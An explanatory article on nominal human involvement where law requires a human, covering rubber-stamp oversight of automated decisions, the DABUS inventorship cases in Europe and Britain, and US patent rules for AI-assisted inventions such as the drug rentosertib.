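# Nominal human involvement: people named or asked to sign because the law requires a human

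## Why laws require a human, and when the human's part is nominal

Nominal human involvement is a human step that satisfies a legal rule but has little or no influence on the result. It occurs where a law requires a human inventor, author or decision-maker and a machine does most of the work. Suppose a benefits office buys software that scores every applicant. When the score is low, the software fills in a refusal and an employee signs it. The employee has two minutes for each file, cannot see how the software calculated the score, and would have to justify any departure from it to a supervisor. The office would have refused the same people without the employee.

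Human involvement is meaningful when the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. Many arrangements fall between nominal and meaningful, and lawyers, regulators and engineers disagree about where to draw the line.

### What the rules are for

An attribution rule is a legal rule that requires people to attribute an invention, a work or a decision to a human. In patent and copyright law, it mainly determines who gets a right, since ownership usually starts with the inventor or author and passes from them to an employer or buyer. Where a decision can kill or ruin someone, the rule also determines who is accountable for it. Rules about credit, jobs or benefits are also meant to protect the person affected by giving them a decision-maker who can hear an explanation, spot a mistake and give reasons.

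Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, divide these purposes more finely, into nine roles. A human may correct the machine's errors or take over in an emergency. A legislature may also want someone to give reasons, respect the dignity of the people affected, carry liability, slow the process down, link the system to its users, or keep a job in existence (the "warm body" role). In the "stand-in" role, the person serves as proof that something has been done. Lawmakers rarely say which role they intend, and Crootof and her co-authors object that nobody can then tell whether the human is filling it.

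How much harm a nominal step does depends on why the law requires a human. If the purpose is only to give a right an owner, a name on a form may be enough, though the right may go to someone who did nothing to earn it. If the purpose is to have someone to blame, a nominal signatory meets it, but may be blamed for a decision they didn't make. If the purpose is to protect someone, such as the applicant in the benefits office, a signature alone provides no protection.

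It is unclear why lawmakers expect a human's presence to reassure people. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, examines European Union technology law, which variously calls for human oversight of a running system, human intervention when automation fails, and human review after a complaint. Schwemer and Koivisto see an untested faith in people behind these provisions. They remark that humans are flawed, but in ways that other humans find familiar.

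### Source, decider, approver

A rule may require a person to be named as the source of an invention or a text, to decide a case, or to approve a result. Naming someone as the source claims that they made it. Deciding means forming a judgement while several outcomes are still open. Approving means accepting or rejecting what someone or something else has already worked out. Nominal involvement often results from putting a person in one of these roles when the rule requires another. For example, an organisation that needs a decider appoints an approver, or a company that needs an inventor names someone who looked over the machine's output and liked it.

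*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines the difference between approving and deciding mathematically. It models the person and the program together as an oracle machine, which in the theory of computation is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source (here, the person) and continues with the answer. A question counts as "real" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the power to halt the program does not count. If none of the questions is real, the program computes the same function whoever the person is, and the person can only let it run or stop it. The paper calls this trivial monitoring. If exactly one question is real and its answer becomes the output, the person performs an endpoint action. If several are real, with no limit fixed in advance, the paper calls it involved interaction.

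Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner, which can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the journey with the driver, starting with the choice of destination. The last of these is an involved interaction, as is developing a text with a chatbot over many rounds, so the scheme applies to authorship as well as decisions. The benefits employee is a trivial monitor if they can only sign the file or hold it up. Chiodo and colleagues see value in that role because stopping a machine can be a crucial safety function, but the person in it contributes nothing to the content of the output.

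### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and regulators usually describe these arrangements in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Some writers add a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews results in bulk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks human-in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest of the three, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume of decisions grows.

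Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal roles. They compare a human in the loop to a gate, because the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is a switch, someone outside a process that runs by default, who can stop it or change its output. An older scale of automation doesn't mark this distinction. At its level 5, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. On Baum and Laux's account, the person has changed from a gate into a switch between these levels, though the change looks like one more small step towards autonomy.

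A mandatory sign-off remains a gate, however routine it has become. The distinction helps identify nominal involvement because a gate ensures only that no decision is issued without the person, not that the person's judgement affects the decision. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking is fully in the loop but, as Baum and Laux put it, does not thereby become an overseer. They reserve that word for someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and who can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A well-prepared person with a switch may therefore protect people better than someone at a gate who approves every case without thinking.

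### How a nominal step arises

The human's part can be nominal largely because of how legislatures word the rules. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict only decisions that an organisation makes "solely" by automated means; the best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Green writes that, if such laws are read literally, "any nominal form of human involvement is sufficient" to escape them. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, made the same point earlier about what he calls quasi-automation, in which a person rubber-stamps the output of an otherwise automatic system.

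So the rule encourages organisations to have a person present. Real review takes time, because someone has to read the file, look for what is missing and write down reasons, and this reduces the speed for which the organisation bought the software. Usually nobody checks whether the review was real. Reviewers who agree with the software leave only a signature and a date, whether or not they paid attention, so an auditor who counts signatures will find nothing wrong.

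The Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of European regulators, stated in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid the rule on solely automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. On that reading, a decision about a person is solely automated if it is taken without meaningful human involvement, even if somebody signed it. Applying this definition still requires finding out what the reviewer does in practice.

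Wagner's case of border police shows how easily a person's discretion can become nominal. Software searches airline booking records and flags passengers who may be criminals. Officers may ignore a flag in theory, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they do, partly because the police use the searches to test and calibrate the system, so even a search that finds nothing is useful. Officers also have little time to decide. According to the EU's border agency, a guard has on average 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. Yet the officer is personally liable for mistakes, while the software's developers are not. Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who know the work, so the case illustrates how discretion can become nominal, but not how often it does.

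Even a reviewer with plenty of time may add little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should cast doubt on it. Psychologists distinguish omission errors, in which the person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from commission errors, in which the person follows the system's advice against contrary evidence. The research that Green reviews found that the bias persists after training, and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) concludes that in safety-critical uses, the human safeguard stops being useful when people treat a suggestion as a decision they cannot challenge.

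### Five questions

Five questions help to tell a meaningful step from a nominal one, whether the person signed a patent form or a strike order:

1. Did the person have the information needed to judge the matter, including what the machine left out?
2. Did the person have the time to use it?
3. Was the person competent to judge this kind of case?
4. Did the person have the authority to change the result, in practice as well as on paper?
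5. Would the result have differed without the person?

Wagner's seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation include information, time, competence and authority. The other three are the support the person receives, whether the person must adapt to the system or the system to the person, and how much liability the person bears. Wagner treats heavy liability as a warning sign because it suggests that the organisation wants the person there to take the blame. Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose work Chiodo and colleagues use, say an overseer also needs intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight and the self-control to act on a judgement. A junior employee with full formal power to refuse, for example, may still be afraid to do so.

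A conscientious reviewer who agrees with a correct recommendation changes nothing, but that doesn't make the review nominal. Baum and Laux point out that a watchful reviewer who doesn't intervene still matters, because they would have stopped a defective output. Reviews are therefore better judged over a series of cases, especially those the machine got wrong. Wagner expects a real decision-maker to disagree with the machine regularly. But Green cites a good deal of evidence that people override algorithms in the wrong cases, so a high override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers change) doesn't prove that review is good, though a rate near zero is grounds for suspicion.

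### Appearance and blame

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be. Two of the four possible combinations mislead. In "faux automation", a service looks automatic but hidden workers do the job. For example, users of an expenses app believed software was reading their receipts when people were transcribing them. In "skeuomorphic humanity", a human appears to be in charge but is not. The term comes from "skeuomorph", a design feature left over from an older technology, such as the shutter click of a phone camera.

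Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give an example of a skeuomorphic human: a clerk at a vehicle registration office who rejects a digital insurance card because the rules require paper, and who has no power to make an exception. The clerk's presence suggests that a good argument might work, so people put effort into appeals that cannot succeed. The public also has trouble debating whether it wants a kind of decision automated if the decision does not look automated. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues do allow that a human face can have value by itself. Many patients would want a person to tell them that they are dying, even if a machine made the prognosis.

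*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about people who take the blame for accidents in systems they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and a person who serves as a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame to protect the system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Newspapers blamed the partial meltdown on human error. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017 and ten sailors died. Its helmsmen had not noticed which station was steering because the notice on the new navigation system was in such small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later committed nearly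 half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

These people were not strictly nominal, since their actions made the outcome worse. But Elish's concept concerns a mismatch between responsibility and control, and someone who always follows a score when signing is an obvious candidate for it, because they have full responsibility on paper and almost no control.

Green uses the same observation to criticize the policies themselves. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make things worse, because the promise of a human check reassures the public about software that agencies should have repaired or dropped, and shifts the blame to front-line staff. After the Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy"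 investigation. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green also finds the Wisconsin Supreme Court's reasoning circular. In 2016 the court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing, but it upheld the sentence before it because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. If judges may use scores only for decisions they would have reached anyway, the scores serve no purpose.

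Green's case is strong on accuracy but less complete than it looks. He cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better design could improve human review by some unknown amount. Several of the purposes that Crootof and colleagues list, including dignity and giving reasons, do not depend on more accurate results. A reviewer who listens and explains may serve these purposes without catching any errors. Green's criticism applies fully to reviewers who only sign, because they serve neither accuracy nor these other purposes. He proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt the software.

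Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use that term, by analogy with greenwashing, for marketing that uses phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look good without saying what the human does. They also see a legal motive. The EU's proposed AI liability directive, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave firms a reason to describe their products that way. They say a claim of human involvement is likely to be humanwashing if the human has no evident effect. This puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, which seems right for an advertisement but could be unfair to a small office that reviews carefully and keeps poor records.

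### Nominal without being a sham

Intent is hard to prove, because an organisation can always say that it wanted a safeguard, and often it did. Wagner argues that Facebook employed content moderators partly to suggest that humans were in control, but he infers this mainly from how algorithms chose which cases reached them, and he grants that the moderators may also have done work that software could not yet do. Inspecting the software may not settle the matter either. Chiodo and colleagues note that it is hard to show that an arrangement is not a facade, since a program can ask a person questions and then ignore the answers.

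A genuine review can also become nominal without anyone intending it. The benefits office might start with a trained reviewer who has twenty minutes for each file, and then its caseload might triple while its staff stays the same. If the reviewer ends up signing whatever matches the score, the applicant is no better off than if the office had planned a deception. "Nominal" describes the effect of the review, while "sham" accuses the organisation and needs evidence that the people in charge knew the reviewer was not really deciding anything and kept the step to satisfy the rule.

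## European patents: naming a person for an invention credited to a machine

In October 2018 Stephen Thaler, an American physicist and computer scientist, applied to the European Patent Office (EPO) for a patent on a food container. The container's wall has a fractal profile, with each bulge on the outside matching a hollow on the inside, which is meant to help with insulation and stacking. Thaler says that he did not invent it and credits DABUS ("Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience"), an AI system that he built, trained and owns. He says that nobody gave DABUS a problem to solve, and that it had only general training in the field, produced the design by itself, and identified it as new and important.

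No court or patent office has established whether this account is true. British judges assumed it was, while the Swiss patent office argued that it was technically impossible. Thaler brought the case as a test, with free legal help from the attorney Ryan Abbott's Artificial Inventor Project, and filed applications around the world. According to the trade magazine R&D World, nearly every country refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. South Africa granted a patent, but without examining the substance of the application. Thaler then tried naming himself, and officials had to decide how much an applicant may say about a machine on a patent form.

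### Why the form needs a name, and why nobody checks it

The European Patent Convention, the treaty under which the European Patent Office (EPO) works, requires every application to include a designation of inventor, which states who made the invention. The main reason is ownership. Under Article 60(1), the right to a patent belongs to the inventor or a "successor in title", such as a company that bought the right, so every applicant must trace it back to an inventor. The EPO's Legal Board of Appeal, in *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), also mentioned the inventor's own rights and the compensation some national laws give inventors. Another purpose is to credit the inventor. Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025), traces the Swiss rule to a 1954 statute that protected the "inventor's honour", which mattered especially to inventors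 who worked as employees.

Rule 19(2) of the Convention states that the EPO "shall not verify the accuracy of the designation". Officials check only that the form identifies someone who could legally be an inventor. The Convention treats the applicant as entitled to apply, and national courts settle disputes about who made the invention. Germany divides the work similarly. Its Federal Court of Justice explained in *DABUS* (2024) that this prevents applications from being held up, and that anyone who claims to be the true inventor can sue for the right to the patent and have the name corrected.

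The arrangement depends on someone having a reason to complain. If a company names its research director instead of the chemist who did the work, the chemist can object, but when a machine did the work, nobody has lost a right, so nobody is likely to object. The public can't complain instead, because the European Patent Office's Legal Board found no basis in the Convention for a public right to know who the inventor is. Inventors may even ask the office to leave their names out of the published patent.

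Thaler's original form named DABUS as the inventor. He claimed the patent for himself, first as the machine's employer and then as its successor in title. The Legal Board dismissed his appeal in December 2021 because an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. It also rejected a fallback request that named no inventor. The Board thought the duty to name an inventor might not apply where no human inventor exists. But an applicant who is not the inventor must still explain where the right came from, and owning a machine does not make anyone its successor in title. The Board added that it knew of no case law that would stop the owner or user of such a machine from naming himself as the inventor.

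On 20 December 2023, the UK Supreme Court also refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. Lord Kitchin noted that Thaler had never claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool", and said that the result might well have been different if he had. Two days later Thaler filed new forms in Britain and at the EPO, this time naming himself as the inventor.

### Five requests at the EPO

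The new European form belonged to a divisional application, one that an applicant splits off from an earlier application. The EPO's examiners refused it, and Thaler appealed. A Technical Board of Appeal considered five requests, which named Thaler in four different ways, in decision T 0528/25 of 5 February 2026 (European Patent Office, *Designation of inventor/DABUS*, 2026).

Thaler put his own name on the form and attached an addendum headed "A machine called 'DABUS' conceived of the present invention". He wrote that he owned, built, trained and used DABUS but was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". He compared himself to a teacher, saying that if he had given the same training to a person who then produced the container, that person would be the inventor. The Board found that the addendum contradicted the form, so it could not tell whether Thaler was designating himself, the machine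 or both. Thaler replied that the form named only him, since he had not ticked the box for additional inventors. The Board didn't accept this because it regarded the addendum as part of the form.

In a revised addendum, Thaler dropped the sentence about traditional criteria and wrote that he had caused DABUS to conceive the container. He submitted it in two requests, which differed only in whether the patent description included a note referring readers to the file. The Board rejected both, reasoning that whoever conceives an invention is its inventor, so the addendum still indicated that DABUS was the inventor. Thaler had also kept the statement that DABUS identified the novelty and salience of the invention, which the Board called the core work of an inventor.

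Thaler next added a German phrase after his name on the form itself: "der die künstliche Intelligenz DABUS dazu veranlasst hat, die Erfindung zu generieren" (who induced the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention). Germany's highest civil court had accepted the same wording, but the Board rejected it, largely because the two offices' forms differ. The EPO's form is for applications where the applicant is not the inventor, or not the only one, so the added phrase left open whether the machine was a second inventor. The German form also covers applicants who are sole inventors, and Thaler had expressly stated on it that the inventor was the applicant.

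On 12 January 2026, less than a month before the hearing, Thaler filed a form with only his name, no addendum and no change to the description. The Board refused to consider it because an applicant may change a request at that stage only in exceptional circumstances, and Thaler could have filed this version long before. The examiners' chairman had twice invited him to make a new request, and he had declined. His lawyers argued that no precedent showed how to name a human so that an admission about AI would not undermine the name. The Board answered that the Legal Board's remark in 2021 had already made the bare name an obvious option. Considering the request would also have meant sending the case back to the examiners, who had not yet decided their other objections. The Board said this would be wasteful even if the request "prima facie overcomes the issue", which suggests that the bare name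 would, on its face, have cured the defect.

The Board considered only whether Thaler's statements were consistent, and he came closer to passing that test when he made fewer of them. It did not decide whether he had invented anything, and it said expressly that it did not have to settle what kind of human contribution is enough.

### The German and Swiss answers

Thaler had made several requests in Germany too. One named DABUS as the inventor, care of Thaler, and another named no inventor. Both failed. Another named Thaler on the form but added to the description that the invention "was created by an artificial intelligence called DABUS". It failed because the Federal Court of Justice could not tell whether the addition described DABUS as a tool or withdrew the naming of Thaler as inventor. The version with "veranlasst" succeeded in June 2024, over the objections of the patent office's president.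 The judges read it as a statement that Thaler was the inventor and DABUS his means. They called the extra words legally irrelevant, so the office could ignore them.

The court also explained why Thaler could truthfully sign. Under German case law, a co-inventor's contribution does not have to be inventive in itself. Judges disregard only contributions that had no influence on the overall success or that were made on another person's instructions. The court therefore held that it is enough for a person to have significantly influenced the overall success, even if the applicant thinks the AI made the main contribution. It did not decide whether making, owning or possessing the system meets this standard, or whether the person must do something closer to the invention, such as training the system for the purpose, starting the search, or choosing among the results.

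The Swiss court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, looked further into the facts, holding a public hearing in October 2024 and then obtaining a statement from Thaler about how DABUS had produced the container. The Swiss patent office maintained that DABUS could not have done so without further human input, though it did not say what input was missing. The court did not resolve that dispute because it found the undisputed facts sufficient. Thaler had been involved in supplying the data and training the system, and he had sent the result to his patent attorneys. The judges concluded from his sending it that he had recognised the result as a patentable invention. They held that these contributions together made him the inventor.

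The judges relied on the view of most scholars they cited, that the inventor of an AI-generated invention is the person who perceives the output and recognises it as patentable. They found this plausible because patentability depends on the result, not on how it was reached. For example, someone who notices that a laboratory accident has produced a useful material can patent it. In the terms used earlier, however, recognition is close to approval, while the form is for naming a source.

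The evidence of recognition was also thin. Thaler had written only that the system put its ideas into ordinary language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". A person might forward a text without recognising an invention in it, for example to ask a lawyer whether it contains one. At the EPO, Thaler maintained that DABUS had recognised the invention. The Swiss court nevertheless ordered the patent office to resume its examination with Thaler as inventor. Because he got only his third choice of wording, the judges treated him as having won one sixth of the case and charged him 3,500 of the 4,200 francs in costs.

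| Authority | What Thaler submitted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| European Patent Office, 2021 | DABUS as inventor | Failed: a machine is not a legal person |
| Federal Court of Justice, 2024 | Thaler, with a note in the description that DABUS created the invention | Failed: the note casts doubt on the name |
| Federal Court of Justice, 2024 | Thaler, who induced DABUS to generate the invention | Succeeded: DABUS appears as a tool |
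| Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025 | Thaler alone | Succeeded: data, training and recognition |
| European Patent Office, 2026 | Thaler, with an addendum that DABUS conceived the invention | Failed: contradiction |
| European Patent Office, 2026 | Thaler, with an addendum that he caused DABUS to conceive it | Failed: contradiction |
| European Patent Office, 2026 | Thaler, with the German phrase | Failed: unclear on the EPO's form |
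| European Patent Office, 2026 | Thaler alone | Too late, though it would have cured the defect on its face |

### Does the rule reward silence?

Thaler's lawyers argued in 2021 that the EPO's approach would force applicants to "mask the identity of the actual inventor". The best evidence for this comes from Britain, where he had filed almost the same addendum. In the High Court of Justice's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), he complained that being transparent had left him worse off, since an applicant who named himself and left out the machine would have met no objection. The deputy judge, Michael Tappin, replied that this was "no doubt correct". The patent office's barrister had already told the Supreme Court that if a form had arrived with Thaler's name on it, the office would have done nothing, because it has no power to ask "was it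 really him?" and does not check that the person exists.

Tappin still ruled against Thaler. An office that cannot investigate a statement may reject one that is "obviously defective", and he found that Thaler's own words identified DABUS as the deviser. He gave the example of an applicant who names himself and a Dr X as inventors, then explains that Dr X devised the invention and he is only her employer. The office could see that this form is wrong without investigating. Tappin suggested that lawmakers might consider requiring applicants to declare AI-generated inventions. In November 2025 the High Court of Justice refused Thaler permission to appeal, and saw no real prospect in the argument that the office should have read the form without its addendum.

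Applicants can still disclose their use of AI. The EPO's Legal Board said that they may explain in the description how an invention came about, and the German court let Thaler mention DABUS on the form itself. These decisions pose little risk to a firm that reports using a model to screen thousands of shapes. Thaler lost because he told the office that the machine, rather than the person on the form, had made the invention. *DABUS at the European Patent Office*, by the law firm CMS, therefore advises applicants to name a human clearly, without commentary that contradicts the name.

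It's hard to blame an office for rejecting a form that its signatory disowns. But a second applicant who has the same kind of machine and holds the same belief about it can pass by not mentioning that belief, and the office has no way of knowing. So the charge of rewarding silence applies to applicants who believe they contributed nothing inventive, but not to the much larger number who think of AI as a tool. Nobody collects data on how many applicants are in the first group, so its size is unknown. R&D World reports that companies file patents on AI-assisted discoveries and list their human scientists as the inventors. Many of those scientists may well deserve the credit.

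In the Court of Appeal in 2021, Lord Justice Birss dissented from the decision to treat Thaler's applications as withdrawn. According to Slaughter and May's *Court of Appeal decides on whether DABUS is a patent inventor*, he thought that Thaler had met his duty by stating his honest belief that DABUS was the inventor and how he derived his right to apply. On that view, applicants who honestly believed a machine was the inventor could say so without losing their applications. They would have no incentive to name a person instead, and the file would record what they believed. The other two judges, and later the Supreme Court, disagreed and read the statute as requiring a person to be named.

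### Does some human always contribute?

The courts answer the charge by saying that naming a person is accurate. The EPO's Technical Board wrote that developing an invention with an AI machine "also requires some human input or influence", and that it is therefore possible in principle to find a person who made a causal contribution. The German judges said that, according to current scientific knowledge, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence.

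The Board argues in part that if no human could count as the inventor of an AI-generated invention, nobody could patent one, even though the Convention's conditions for patentability do not exclude such inventions. This is a good reason to read "inventor" generously, but it doesn't show that any particular person contributed enough to qualify.

Whether Thaler contributed enough to be an inventor depends on which step is considered. Without him, DABUS would not have existed to produce the container, but by his own account he had no influence on the shape of the wall. The design would have been the same if an assistant had collected the output that day and sent it to the attorneys. Even if they agree on all the facts, a court that gives weight to building and training the machine can therefore call him an inventor, while Thaler, who looks for whoever had the idea, says he is not one.

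Thaler's comparison with a teacher is difficult for the courts, because nobody credits a professor with a former student's invention. The decisions do not answer it directly. One possible reply is that the student is a person who can hold the right, whereas with a machine the only people involved are its makers and users. That would explain why the law credits the human closest to the invention, but it would also mean that this person gets the credit partly because no one else is eligible.

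DABUS is an easy case in one respect, because Thaler built, trained, used and owned it and collected the result. In an ordinary company, different people do these things. An AI developer's staff train the model, a customer's engineer types in the problem, and a colleague picks the best of fifty answers. Scholars whom the Bundesverwaltungsgericht cites disagree about which of these people is the inventor. Some favour whoever combines the data in an original way, and others favour the user who sets the task. The court thought that someone who made several relevant contributions would probably qualify as a co-inventor. It doubted that paying for the system could be enough, a question the German judges had left open.

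An experiment published in February 2026 shows how the test might work in a laboratory. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, and OpenAI connected the model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it designed and ran more than 36,000 protein synthesis experiments over six months. The cost of synthesis fell 40 percent below the previous benchmark. R&D World reports that staff improved the reagents and decided when to show the model a recent paper, but the model had already proposed a change of reagent that proved central to the result. Nobody applied for a patent. If Ginkgo had, its scientists could probably have argued that they significantly influenced the overall success, which supports the courts' claim that a human contribution is easy to find. But they would have had more trouble claiming the change of reagent as their idea.

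Both courts also tied their claim to the present state of technology. The Swiss judges wrote that, on the prevailing view, AI systems cannot yet identify problems and develop solutions without human help, and that a human contribution becomes harder to trace as the systems become more autonomous. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz, in *Inventorship and IP after Knowledge-Creating AI*, thinks that practice is already moving away from the rule. He uses the Swiss ruling as an example of courts keeping a requirement in form while human contributions become "increasingly nominal". He proposes separating the functions that the concept of inventor now combines, so that the law could give someone the right to a machine's invention without declaring that they thought of it. He would not call machines inventors or keep a merely formal requirement.

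### Is the name a false statement?

Thaler has objected to the wording accepted in Germany. "They didn't ask me if that's the correct statement to make," he told R&D World, adding that "DABUS is not a prompting system". But the phrase came from his own fallback request, and his representatives used it again at the EPO. Translation may be part of the problem. "Veranlasst" means caused or induced, while "prompted", which appears in English versions of the decision, suggests someone typing an instruction into a chatbot. Even "induced" fits poorly with his account that DABUS worked without anyone giving it a task. If that account is accurate, the German wording makes his part sound more specific than it was.

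His representatives also told the EPO's Technical Board that he wrote the addendum partly because misrepresenting oneself as an inventor is an offence in many jurisdictions, including the United States. The Board recorded the argument but did not rule on it. German law also requires truthful statements to the patent office, but the Federal Court of Justice saw no conflict between that duty and naming a person. It treated "inventor" on the form as a legal category that includes a person who significantly influenced the result, even if they believe that the machine did more.

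That reply works for an applicant who knows the legal test and honestly believes they meet it. It helps less if they believe they contributed nothing significant, and it works only where the test is as generous as Germany's. Under US law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite idea of the whole of it in their mind. An inventor who files in several countries may therefore sign truthfully in Germany or Switzerland but make a false statement in the United States on the same facts.

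## United States patents: building a record of human conception

In the United States, the test of inventorship is conception. Courts define this as the formation, in the inventor's mind, of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea is complete once someone with ordinary skill in the field could make the invention from it without extensive research or experiment. German judges instead ask whether a person significantly influenced the result.

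Inventors don't have to build the invention or know that it will work. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that the named inventors had conceived of treating HIV with the drug AZT once they settled on it for that purpose, although they were unsure whether it would help patients. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health later confirmed that AZT acted against the virus, but this did not make them co-inventors.

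In *Ex parte Smernoff* (1982), the patent office's appeal board held that posing a problem does not by itself make someone an inventor. The Federal Circuit wrote in the AZT case that an inventor needs "a particular solution to the problem at hand", and that a general goal or research plan is not enough. A chemist who asks a colleague for a molecule that stops lung scarring has only posed a problem. If the colleague comes up with one, the colleague is the inventor. If a computer program produces it, there may be no inventor, because the Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the American DABUS case, that only a human can be one.

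### From significant contribution to conception alone

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has given two different answers to this problem. Its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) used a test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), which courts use to decide which collaborators count as inventors. Under the Pannu factors, each person must contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or to its reduction to practice, which means making it work. The contribution must not be insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention. The person must also do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

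The office applied these factors even to one person working alone with an AI system. It accepted that an AI may do things that would count as inventing if a human did them, so examiners had to assess the human's contribution to each claim separately. Claims are the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. If no human had contributed significantly to a claim, the applicant had to cancel or amend it.

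Under the 2024 guidance, someone who only presented a problem to an AI might not be an inventor, but someone who constructed a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be. Recognising the output as an invention was not necessarily enough, especially if any specialist could see its use. Changing the output significantly might be enough, as might a successful experiment with it in some fields. A person who built or trained the system for a specific problem could qualify, but a person who only owned or oversaw it could not. The Swiss judges who accepted Thaler relied partly on his recognition that the container was patentable, which an American examiner applying these principles would have given little weight.

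In November 2025 the office withdrew all of this. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) limits the Pannu factors to cases with multiple human contributors. The office reasons that a machine cannot be a joint inventor, so when one person works with a machine there is no joint inventorship to analyse. It compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, which may "generate ideas" but remain tools. The office then asks only whether the person conceived the invention, which it takes to mean knowing every feature that the claim requires.

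This standard is stricter on paper, since a person now needs the complete invention in mind, where before a significant share in it was enough. But the office also withdrew the 2024 principles, including the warning about people who merely recognise what the machine produced, and did not say whether someone can conceive an invention by reading it in the machine's output. A chemist who has read the structure of a molecule knows every feature of it. Almost anyone who reads the output carefully could pass if "formation in the mind" includes taking in a finished answer, but many users of generative software will fail if the idea has to originate with them.

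The US standard for human conception is demanding, but the patent office does little to check that the people named on an application meet it before granting a patent. Under both versions of the guidance, the office presumes that they are the true inventors. In 2024 it also told examiners to evaluate the evidence in the file and elsewhere, and to reject a claim if the named person had not contributed enough. It reminded them that they could demand information from the applicant. The 2025 guidance contains no such instructions, and the only rejection it orders is for applications that name an AI as an inventor. The general regulations on candour and requests for information still apply, but examiners ordinarily see names and signed declarations, not laboratory records.

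When a foreign application names a person and a machine as joint inventors, the USPTO requires the American form to list only the person. Its 2024 guidance also required that person to have contributed significantly, but the new version requires only that the person be "identified as the inventor". The office can therefore know that the applicant credited a machine with part of the invention and still ask only that the form leave the machine out.

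### Four molecules

A lot of money may depend on who invented rentosertib, a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a usually fatal scarring of the lungs). *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in a small phase 2a trial, patients on a 60-milligram dose gained 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while the placebo group lost 20.3.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico Medicine used two programs to find the drug. The researchers used the first, PandaOmics, to look for a target, a protein on which a drug could act. They chose the disease and supplied data from patients' tissue. They also restricted the search to kinases, enzymes that pass signals within cells, and switched on filters for novelty and for proteins that a small molecule could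 affect. The program ranked a kinase called TNIK first. Scientists had already linked TNIK to several processes that drive fibrosis, but had not studied it as a target in this disease.

The second program, Chemistry42, designed the molecules to quite specific instructions from the team. The team chose the pocket on TNIK where the drug should bind, the usual one for kinases. It configured the program to produce structures that form a hydrogen bond with the amino acid Cys108 in that pocket, and gave priority to structures with a water-repelling part that would reach deep into the cavity behind. The program then generated candidates, and the team selected, synthesised and tested some that were new and practical to make. The first ones bound TNIK strongly, but they dissolved poorly and liver preparations broke them down quickly. Optimisation then led to rentosertib. The work took about 18 months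 from finding the target to naming a candidate for preclinical development.

Before Chemistry42 proposed anything, the team had more than a general aim, because they knew the target, the pocket and one of the bonds. But many molecules could meet these requirements, and a claim to one molecule requires someone to have conceived that molecule. Much would depend on the optimisation stage. A chemist who saw why a compound dissolved badly and decided which group of atoms to replace would have formed part of the idea, whereas one who asked the program for something more soluble and accepted the result would only have posed another problem.

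Whether a human conceived the invention can also depend on how the claims are worded. *Analogs for the Treatment of Disease*, an application on TNIK inhibitors that the European Patent Office published in 2024, describes compounds by general formulas that each cover many molecules. If chemists wrote such a formula by working out what the program's successful candidates had in common, they might have conceived the family of molecules even if none of them conceived its best member.

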